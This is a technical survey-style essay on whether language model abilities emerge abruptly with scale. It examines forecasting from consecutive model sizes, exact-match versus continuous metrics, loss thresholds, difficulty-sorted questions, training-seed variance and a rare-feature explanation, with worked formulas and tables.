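A comparison of consecutive model sizes can also show whether a task that improved quickly at one step will improve quickly at the next. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tested this with published results for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one.

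The first gain barely predicted the second. Gopher's gains up to 7 billion parameters did not correlate with its gains from 7 to 280 billion on either BIG-Bench or MMLU. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained about 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04).

The writer Gwern replied that the method was bound to hide any pattern. Percentage scores compress differences near 0% and 100%. They are also noisy, because each task has a limited number of questions and training the same model again would change its scores. Gwern also argued that dozens of tasks amounted to a single comparison, because all the results came from the same few models.

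The author repeated the Gopher analysis in log-odds and still found no correlation. Adjusting for the guessing floor on MMLU did not change the result. The author also argued that noise should produce a negative correlation, not zero, because of regression to the mean. If the medium model scores too high on a task by chance, the gain from small to medium looks too large and the gain from medium to large looks too small. The smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation. A commenter later noted that the PaLM results seemed to show a positive one, especially in log-odds.

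A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose each task has its own rate of improvement, the same for both steps, and that these rates have variance v across tasks. Each score also has independent noise with variance s². The correlation between the two gains is then

(v − s²) / (v + 2s²)

With noise alone, the correlation is −0.5, and it is zero if the variances v and s² are equal. The author is therefore right that noise alone can't explain the result. But a zero correlation doesn't show that tasks have no lasting differences, because those differences could be about the same size as the noise. The author considered this possibility and thought the two were unlikely to cancel every time. One commenter used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that earlier gains did carry some information because the correlation was near zero instead of negative.

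The wide spacing between model sizes could also explain this. If performance on each task follows its own S-shaped curve, the steep part may fall entirely between two consecutive sizes. The task would then improve in only one of the two steps, depending on whether its curve rises early or late. On MMLU, the smaller models were mostly guessing, so their first gains contained little information.

The analysis also doesn't test for acceleration. Gains could accelerate on every task with a perfect correlation, if each task gained twice as much in the second step as in the first, or with no correlation, if the tasks accelerated by unrelated amounts. It does show that two gains on a single task are a poor basis for forecasting a third model's score.

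### What longer series add

Forecasts improve with data from more model sizes. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes from 11 designs, covering a 100,000-fold range of training compute. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted S-shaped curves linking loss to benchmark scores. To test the curves, they left the strongest models out of the fit and predicted their scores.

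Predictions of overall scores on MMLU and a hard subset of BIG-Bench across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 points on average. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict, with errors below 10% for more than half of the tasks but very large errors for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Epoch AI concluded that earlier studies had found scores unpredictable because they looked at too few models. But even with a long series of models, curves fitted only to the weak ones gave poor predictions when scores later rose steeply.

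Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly. Some of these patterns depended on the experiment. Scores on one common-sense test changed direction in one study but improved smoothly in another, and scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend when the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

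Past scores can still help predict later ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast the rest of a model's training run from the first fifth. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves based on loss. A version given only past accuracy beat those curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks. These forecasts follow a single model through training, where measurements are close together, so they don't overturn the 2022 result for widely spaced sizes, but they suggest that the earlier failure was due more to sparse data than to random progress.

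*Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, reports that forecasts have larger errors on benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more within a training run. Results from several model sizes on a benchmark with steady scores are therefore better evidence than a dramatic result from three models.

### Fitting the ratio of two errors

Many-model data can also answer a slightly different question, whether reasoning improves faster than some other ability. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compare two kinds of test by fitting a curve to the ratio of their errors. If each error falls as a power law in scale F, the ratio is also a power law:

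Error on the test of interest / error on the baseline test = γ × F^Δβ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the rate on the test of interest. A negative Δβ means performance is improving faster on the test of interest. Both errors come from the same models, so a generally weak model tends to raise both, and part of that effect cancels in the ratio.

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs. They interpret the direction of a trend only if it passes a bootstrap test, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data to see how much the slope varies. For models trained on one of the datasets, loss on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects fell from 2.45 to 1.56, while loss on the humanities fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The humanities improved faster, with loss falling from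 1.29 times the science and mathematics loss to 1.03 times.

The same method could compare a reasoning test with a grammar test. A negative Δβ would show that reasoning error falls faster than grammar error, but not that reasoning improves at an increasing rate. The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement for each test, so a jump would appear as a poor fit instead of a larger Δβ. The method also needs a wide range of scales and little variation from anything other than scale, which three commercial models can rarely provide.

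For most of these models, size and training data increased together. To separate the two effects, Held and colleagues compared loss on several regional varieties of English. Increasing model size alone changed the gaps between the varieties, much as increasing both had. Increasing the data alone lowered loss on every variety but left the gaps almost unchanged.

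## How can all-or-nothing scoring turn steady improvement into a jump?

Suppose a model earns credit only if it writes ten tokens in a row correctly. With a 75% chance of getting each token right, it succeeds about 6% of the time. With a 95% chance, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Raising the chance per token by about a quarter therefore raises the score about tenfold.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that arithmetic like this explains many reported jumps. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to AIhub's interview with Miranda, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

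### From loss to exact match

The argument starts from a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in model size N:

loss(N) = (c / N)^a

Here c is a constant and a is a positive exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting a token right is exp(−loss). If the answer has L tokens, and an error on one token makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely, then

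Exact-match score = exp(−L × loss)

Nothing in this formula jumps. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth fall in loss would support the same argument.

Five hypothetical models must each write a ten-token answer. Each model is four times the size of the previous one and has half the loss, so a is 0.5.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Exact match | Points gained | Ratio to previous score | Expected wrong tokens |
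|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2% | – | – | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 5.0% | 4.7 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 22.3% | 17.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 0.075 | 47.2% | 24.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 0.0375 | 68.7% | 21.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Someone who tested only the three smallest models would report that gains were speeding up, while someone who tested only the three largest would report that they were tailing off. Yet the loss halves at every step, and the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

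Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the rise look more abrupt. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model has a 78% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to lack the ability altogether. If the developer had never built the second- and third-largest models, the published scores would be 0.2%, 5% and 69%.

### How much depends on independence?

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but the formula can hold without it. Zhao and Ren use the probability of getting each step right given that all the earlier steps were right. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a completely correct answer, even if errors tend to come together. This holds for a model that draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer every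 time, so the formula is only a rough guide to its score.

The formula's assumption that every question is equally difficult matters more. In the table, the second model has a total loss of 3 on each answer and scores 5%. If half the questions had a total loss of 1 and the other half 5, the average would still be 3, but the score would be about 19%. A mixture of difficulties therefore tends to spread the rise over a wider range of sizes, but it can also concentrate the rise in a narrower range. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a benchmark whose easy questions get worse with size while its hard ones improve. The two trends offset each other until one stops, and the overall score then starts to climb.

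GPT-3's addition scores show that the loss per token can differ greatly between similar tasks. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit sums right. If those sums have four-digit answers and each digit is equally likely to be right, the model gets each digit right about 95% of the time. At that rate, it would get the five-digit answers to four-digit sums right about 76% of the time. It solved only about 25% of them, so its accuracy per digit was also lower on the longer sums.

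### Where the score accelerates and where it is superlinear

The formula also determines the range of scores in which acceleration can occur. Schaeffer and colleagues don't give this range, but deriving it takes only a few lines.

The total loss on the answer is u = L × loss, so the score is exp(−u). Making the model 1% larger cuts u by about a%, which raises the score by about a × u percent of its current value. The score therefore grows faster than the model only if a × u is greater than 1, which means the score is below exp(−1/a).

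On a log scale of model size, the score stops accelerating at a different point. A 1% increase in size adds points in proportion to u × exp(−u), which is largest when u equals 1. As the model grows, u falls, so each 1% increase adds more points than the last until the score reaches 1/e, about 37%, and fewer after that. This 37% threshold is the same for every answer length and exponent.

The exponent matters a great deal for everything else:

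| Exponent a | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase in size | Score is superlinear in size only below | Most points a tenfold increase can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 16% | 0.0002% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 13.5% | 40 |
| 0.93 | 88% | 34% | 66 |

Kaplan and colleagues found the first exponent for loss on ordinary text. If loss on a reasoning task fell that slowly, the score would be superlinear only while the model got fewer than about two answers in a million right. No tenfold increase in size could add more than about 6 points, which is too small to call a jump. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't by itself turn the slow improvement in general text prediction into a sudden rise. The loss on the task has to fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

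When answers are longer, the exact-match score starts to rise at a larger model size. According to *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), if an answer has k separate fields and the error on each is bounded by a power law with exponent α, the scale at which exact match becomes visible increases by a factor of k^(1/α). In the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.5, a model must be four times as large to reach the same score when the answer is twice as long.

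When the score is plotted against the logarithm of model size, the power-law formula predicts that longer answers shift the curve to the right without changing its shape. The rise looks more sudden for long answers mainly because more of the tested models fall on the flat part near zero. Longer answers do make the rise steeper when the horizontal axis shows the chance of success per token.

Some critics attribute the jumps to the logarithmic axis. Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that one of the best-known jumps is still visible on an ordinary axis, and that a log scale suits models whose sizes grow by multiplication. The axis does affect the curve's shape. With an exponent of 0.5, the curve bends upward only while accuracy is below 5% on an ordinary axis, and below 37% on a log axis.

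### Trying the formula on GPT-3's addition scores

Three-digit addition is a useful case because the jump is so large. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, projects about 32% for the largest model, about 48 points below its actual score.

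The exact-match formula gives a very different projection. Taking −ln(score) recovers the total loss on the answer, which is 4.6 for the smallest of the three models and 2.5 for the middle one. A power law through those two values has an exponent of about 0.78. Extending it to 175 billion parameters gives a total loss of 0.33 and a score of about 72%. This projection removes most of the apparent surprise, and calculating it doesn't require the length of the answer.

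This projection is fragile because it was made after the fact and on one famous task. The survey also rounds its figures, so the smallest model's true score could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which alone moves the projection between about 63% and 81%. Even so, a smooth curve comes close to the observed score.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain why GPT-3's errors on sums shrank far faster with size than its errors in general, because the formula starts from that fast decline. The exponent of 0.78 is about ten times the exponent for ordinary text, and the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters implies an even higher one, about 0.93.

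### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

When the target had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the largest model size. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. The difference in shape could therefore come only from the scoring.

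They then generated more test problems to measure the low scores properly. Every model did better than chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of required digits increased, as the formula implies.

Berti and colleagues were not persuaded. They point out that the edit-distance curves have irregularities, that the paper does not statistically test how well the formula fits the data, and that it plots the improved accuracy measurements on a logarithmic vertical axis. On that axis, a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 0.1% to 1%.

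They are right that the gain in accuracy doesn't "evaporate", as the paper's captions put it, because a user of the largest model gets far more correct sums. But the formula predicts a large gain in that range, so the gain isn't evidence against the formula. A bigger weakness is that there were only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

### Which metrics produce jumps?

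Other developers kept their models private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that a real leap in ability should appear under every sensible metric, while one caused by the scoring should appear only under certain metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for possible leaps using an emergence score with the same formula as "breakthroughness", which is roughly the range of the scores divided by the median difference in score between neighbouring model sizes. At most five of 39 metrics showed any possible emergence. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. The listed cases used only four metrics, and more than 92% used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, both of which are all-or-nothing.

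That pattern fits the explanation, but the percentage is hard to interpret without a base rate. If those two metrics also produced most of the results in BIG-Bench, they would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. The comparison with the 39 metrics is also imperfect, since at least seven of them measure bias or fairness, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to show a leap in ability.

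Berti and colleagues also object to the emergence score. They read the paper as counting a case as emergent only if it scores above 100, though the paper states no such cut-off. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median difference between successive models is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

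The objection applies to the emergence score's formula as well as to the choice of cut-off. Four models with scores of 10.0%, 10.1%, 10.2% and 12.0% get an emergence score of 20, although the total rise is only two percentage points. The formula produces high values mostly when results are nearly flat among the smaller models.

In the ten-token example, the emergence score depends heavily on which models someone tests. The original five models give a score of 3.5, slightly lower than the 4 that five evenly rising results would give. Adding five smaller models, each a quarter of the size of the next, raises the score to about 278, even though all ten models follow the same smooth formula. The five new models get practically every answer wrong.

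Some apparent jumps could also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, or some 88,000 possible combinations.

They could also rescore one private model family, LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade, its Brier score improved smoothly. Berti and colleagues counted only three tasks in this test and noticed that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, hadn't shown a jump under multiple-choice grade. That leaves two tasks as evidence. Other researchers have reported jumps that remain under a continuous metric.

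### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring can create jumps by producing them in image models, whose abilities had not been known to change abruptly.

In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, that share stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

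Two other experiments changed how many answers had to be right at once. Networks that classified handwritten digits improved steadily when each digit counted separately, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when every digit in a group had to be right. The same happened with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when they had to classify every handwritten character in a series correctly.

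These experiments prove that a metric can be enough to create a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model, because a real change in ability would produce a similar curve under the same metric. Schaeffer and colleagues say in their limitations section that they are not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Readers can easily take the "mirage" in their title as a stronger claim than the one they defend.

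### Why multiple choice is harder to predict

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because they have no long answer in which errors can multiply. Only the model's most probable option is scored, so a tiny change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Averaging over a benchmark's questions should smooth out most of those flips. Suppose a small model gets 100 questions wrong, and each tenfold increase in size improves the correct option's margin over its strongest rival by 10 percentage points. If the correct option starts 15 points behind on every question, the model still gets none right after one tenfold increase, then all of them right after two. If the deficits are spread evenly between 0 and 50 points, the model gets 20 more questions right with each increase. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes the benchmark average jump only if many questions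 flip at about the same model size.

The flips are also hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 is right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the whole 0.6.

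The researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely each question's score followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a score whose correlation with compute was above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option among all possible text. When they divided that option's probability by the total probability of all the answer options, the share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

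The Brier score didn't solve this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. In the example above, it is 0.48 if the other three options share the remaining probability equally and 0.72 if one of them takes it all (lower is better). This qualifies the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous metrics such as the Brier score for forecasting. A continuous metric removes the sudden flip when the correct option overtakes its rival, but it can still move unpredictably as the model's probabilities shift among the wrong options.

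Larger models often gave more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones, perhaps because they had become better at recognising plausible answers. In principle, a forecaster could predict the probability of each wrong option separately. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether such forecasts would work. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the relationship between these probabilities becomes more regular at larger sizes.

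### Is only the complete answer useful?

The most common reply to the 2023 paper is that exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei accepts that 37 is closer than −2.591, but thinks partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. Koyejo, by contrast, argued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that 376 is a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

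Token edit distance doesn't capture Koyejo's point very well. When the correct answer is 378, 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, but 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. Berti and colleagues make the same criticism using 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 needs only one correction but is off by 7,000. Wei's charge of arbitrariness is therefore fair for this metric. It is weaker against the loss on the correct answer, which is calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so nobody has to decide how much a near miss is worth.

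Windows on Theory's blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once they approach a metre. The essay accepts that many reported jumps in model ability disappear under another metric, but argues that the sharp rise is real for reasoning. A long argument works only if every step does, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise holds that the dispute is about both the mathematical form of a score and what the score means for mastery of the task.

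This reply is convincing for programs and proofs, and all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to mark a single answer. But a model with a low success rate can still be useful when its answers are easy to check. For example, a model that writes a working program 5% of the time has about an even chance of producing at least one in 14 independent attempts, and a set of tests can pick it out.

The reply also doesn't settle whether anyone could have predicted the rise. A coach can measure the height of each jump and estimate when an athlete will be able to clear the hurdle. But for many reasoning tasks, according to the essay, nobody knows in advance which smaller skills to measure. Even with an accurate forecast of a larger model's loss, we may not be able to predict which new problems it will solve.

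Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict the all-or-nothing score. Wei suggests testing this by using the accuracy and loss of small models to forecast a large model's loss, then converting that forecast into an exact-match score. At the time of writing, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. The addition example passes a crude version of the test, but only in hindsight. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said that jumps also occur in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics, where there is no long answer to which the exact-match formula could apply.

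## Do some jumps remain under continuous measures?

Many jumps disappear when researchers switch from all-or-nothing scoring to a continuous metric. The scoring method is a less complete explanation for tasks where even the probability of the right answer stays flat over a wide range of scale and then starts to rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reported the best-known case of jumps that remain under continuous measures. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. They used the same basic design, vocabulary and mixture of English and Chinese text for all the models.

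The twelve tests covered six kinds of task in both English and Chinese: factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and school mathematics. Du and colleagues plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Scores improved from the start on eight tests. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token, and then climbed gradually. All three large models followed roughly the same curve.

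Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score (lower is better) began improving earlier, but they argue that this early improvement didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model can improve its Brier score while ignoring the question. If the four options are right equally often, always giving option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5, while always giving each option 25% scores 0.75. The models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

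They made the same objection to the smooth Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA. They suspect that the 2023 paper divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models may only show that overconfidence fell as the models got larger.

This is good evidence that continuous scoring doesn't remove the threshold on exams. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match. Their correlations suggest that GSM8K scores were rising slowly near zero before the threshold, as the exact-match formula predicts. The rank correlation between score and loss, which is −1 if the score rises every time the loss falls, was −0.975 for GSM8K and −0.804 for MMLU. If GSM8K scores had been pure noise above a loss of 2.2, their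 correlation with loss would probably have been as weak as MMLU's.

The evidence for what happens below the loss threshold also comes from only the three long training runs, because the 28 extra models all stayed close to chance on the four tests. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this vocabulary and mixture of text, because both affect the loss.

### Is a bend in the curve a jump?

In a jump, the score itself changes suddenly. In a bend, only the slope does. Du and colleagues describe an emergent ability with this formula, where L is the training loss and η is the threshold:

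Score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss falls, but it can start from zero. The MMLU results fit that description, so they show a bend. Training models at more intermediate sizes would distinguish a bend from a jump. With a bend, the largest gap between neighbouring scores would keep shrinking as researchers added sizes, while with a jump one gap would stay large.

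A bend in the curve is still enough to make a simple forecast wrong. If every small model scores 25%, a straight line through their scores projects 25% for the large model too. If the large model scores higher than that, the ability counts as emergent under the definition of Wei and colleagues.

A bend can also make growth look superlinear over a short range of model sizes. Suppose the score above chance is zero up to some threshold size and then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of size. Doubling a model that is 10% larger than the threshold multiplies its score above chance by about eight. Doubling a model that is twice the threshold size exactly doubles that score, and the factor is smaller for larger models, so growth is superlinear only for models less than twice the threshold size.

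Even the bend may be a smooth curve that starts very low. Imagine a four-option question on which the correct option's advantage over each wrong one, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, doubles with every fixed drop in loss. If the advantage starts at 0.02, the correct option's probability goes through these values:

25.4%, 25.8%, 26.5%, 28.1%, 31.5%, 38.7%, 54.5%

On a graph this looks like a flat line followed by a rise. A reader would probably put the threshold near the fourth or fifth value, although nothing special happens there. The first few changes in accuracy would also be hard to detect because they are so small. A score of 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1.2 points on C-Eval's 1,346. Du and colleagues' results therefore show roughly where improvement becomes visible but can't rule out slight improvement before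 that.

### Easy and hard questions can cancel out

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers a different explanation for the flat part. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and plotted the results against training compute.

Their continuous metric is based on p, the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives the options. The score is −(1 − p)², so a perfect answer scores 0 and an even guess among four options scores about −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

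On a set of questions in Persian, accuracy rose suddenly but the continuous score improved smoothly, as expected if the jump is an artefact of the metric. On MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test, the continuous score still rose sharply beyond a certain amount of compute.

Wu and Lo then grouped each task's questions by difficulty. On the easiest questions, scores rose with compute, fell, and then rose again. On the hardest, they fell at first and rose later. At low compute, the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started to rise again.

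They link the temporary fall on easy questions to double descent, in which a network's error on new data rises as the network grows, then falls again at still larger sizes. For hard questions, they suggest that models first learn to answer a simpler question. One MMLU item asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs gave an average probability of 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". These models gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the negation doesn't explain that.

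The sorting method may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo call a question easy if models below the threshold scored well on it, and then plot the scores of those same models. Suppose the smallest models assign every option a probability of 25%. Slightly larger models are no better at answering, but they favor some options arbitrarily, so they assign the correct option 40% on one question and 10% on another. The score rises from −0.56 to −0.36 on the first question and falls from −0.56 to −0.81 on the second. The first question therefore counts as easy and the second as hard, so scores seem to improve with scale on easy questions and get worse on hard ones. The average barely changes, from −0.56 to −0.59.

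Arbitrary preferences could therefore explain why the curves first move apart, but not why both later rise. Sorting the questions with a separate set of models would test this better. Either way, a flat average can hide large changes on individual questions, even under a continuous metric.

Wu and Lo also used the groups to forecast the rise. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two projections and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method projected the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve did not. But they used the full results to locate the threshold, and they chose the types of curve after seeing the shapes. The method would be more convincing if it worked on a task whose threshold no model had yet reached.

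### Two outcomes at the same size

The results so far include one score for each model at each level of training, but training the same model again with a different random seed can give very different results. The seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the parameters' initial values and the order of the examples. With only one model per size, researchers can't see how much the seed affects the score.

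In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size, using different random seeds, to add numbers with up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, failures and successes. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures.

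An invented example shows how the same results can look gradual or sudden. Assume that a successful model scores 80% and a failed one scores 0%:

| Size | Chance of success | Average of many models | Most common score | One model per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% or 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

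The average rises by exactly 16 points at each step, but a developer who trained one model per size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 80% at some size. In most other cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

The paper gives real examples from a counting task, in which one seed produced almost even growth and another produced a sudden jump across the same range of sizes. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the comparison fairer, because models of different sizes still start with unrelated parameters.

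This variation adds error to any comparison of consecutive sizes. In the table, scores at the third size have a standard deviation of 40 points between training runs, which adding test questions wouldn't reduce.

Averages can also be misleading. On the counting task, making the models wider at first lowered their average accuracy because fewer of them succeeded, even though the successful ones kept getting better.

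To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, the researchers took the highest token loss in each correct answer and averaged these losses over the test. This metric has no cut-off, and the addition models still formed two clusters. The metric is strict, though, because one badly predicted token can give an otherwise good answer a poor score. The researchers chose it because errors were rare and averaging over all the tokens would have hidden them. A less strict metric might have separated the clusters less clearly.

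The group of successful addition models appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or once each layer had two attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. On the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never handled longer sequences, however wide the models were. A skill can therefore require a minimum size, but most models at that size may still fail, so someone who trains one model per size will often overestimate the minimum.

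The evidence from large language models is less direct. The researchers took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news articles and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some models scored close to 0% and the rest scored about 25% or more. A statistical test confirmed that the distribution of the loss on the answers across seeds also had more than one peak. The distribution of the loss on the training data had only one.

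But guessing would also score 25%. The two clusters mainly separate models that give a valid option from models that don't, so they differ in following a format rather than in reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around 25% or higher, but it trained on its data five times and the smaller version only twice, so size may not be the only reason.

### Why small models might miss a skill

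Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose a cause that doesn't depend on scoring. They begin with a simple network that learns several tasks through one shared layer. Each task has its own set of features, and a layer of width N has room for N features in total. They prove that the best possible network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

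Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.01. Nine features of the common task have a higher utility, so the network learns nothing about the rare task until its width reaches ten. If the rare task made up only 0.01% of the data, the network would need a width of 100 to start learning it.

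In this example, the loss on the rare task is a continuous metric, yet it doesn't improve at all below the critical width. If the rare task had only one feature, its loss would drop to zero in a single step. The total loss would hardly change, because the task is a small part of the data. Overall loss can therefore fall smoothly even when there is a real jump on one task.

Huang and colleagues also describe how this happens during training. A small network learns something from a rare example, but updates from the common tasks overwrite it before the next one arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks cause weaker updates and the rare skill can build up. In one experiment, the researchers showed the rare examples in bursts 1,280 steps apart but kept their overall frequency the same. Between bursts, narrow networks lost most of what they had learned,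 while wide networks kept more of it.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. One was to compare two symbols that had a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The number of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of training data to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks when the examples were less frequent, and they also solved examples they hadn't seen in training.

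The updates inside the models fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, with 0 meaning unrelated. The alignment was 0.10 ± 0.09 for the 20-million-parameter model, which they interpret as random collisions with the task, and practically zero (± 0.02) for the 1-billion-parameter model.

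The experiments on language models varied only how frequent the tasks were, although the abstract says that only the larger models learned the "infrequent and complex" tasks. The researchers varied complexity only in the simple network, because it is hard to define for natural tasks. They also tested only five sizes of language model and no ordinary reasoning benchmarks, so the study identifies a possible cause of jumps but doesn't show that it caused any of the well-known ones. If rarity is the obstacle, adding examples may work as well as adding parameters. That would fit the high mathematics scores of recent small models, whose developers trained them on far more mathematics.

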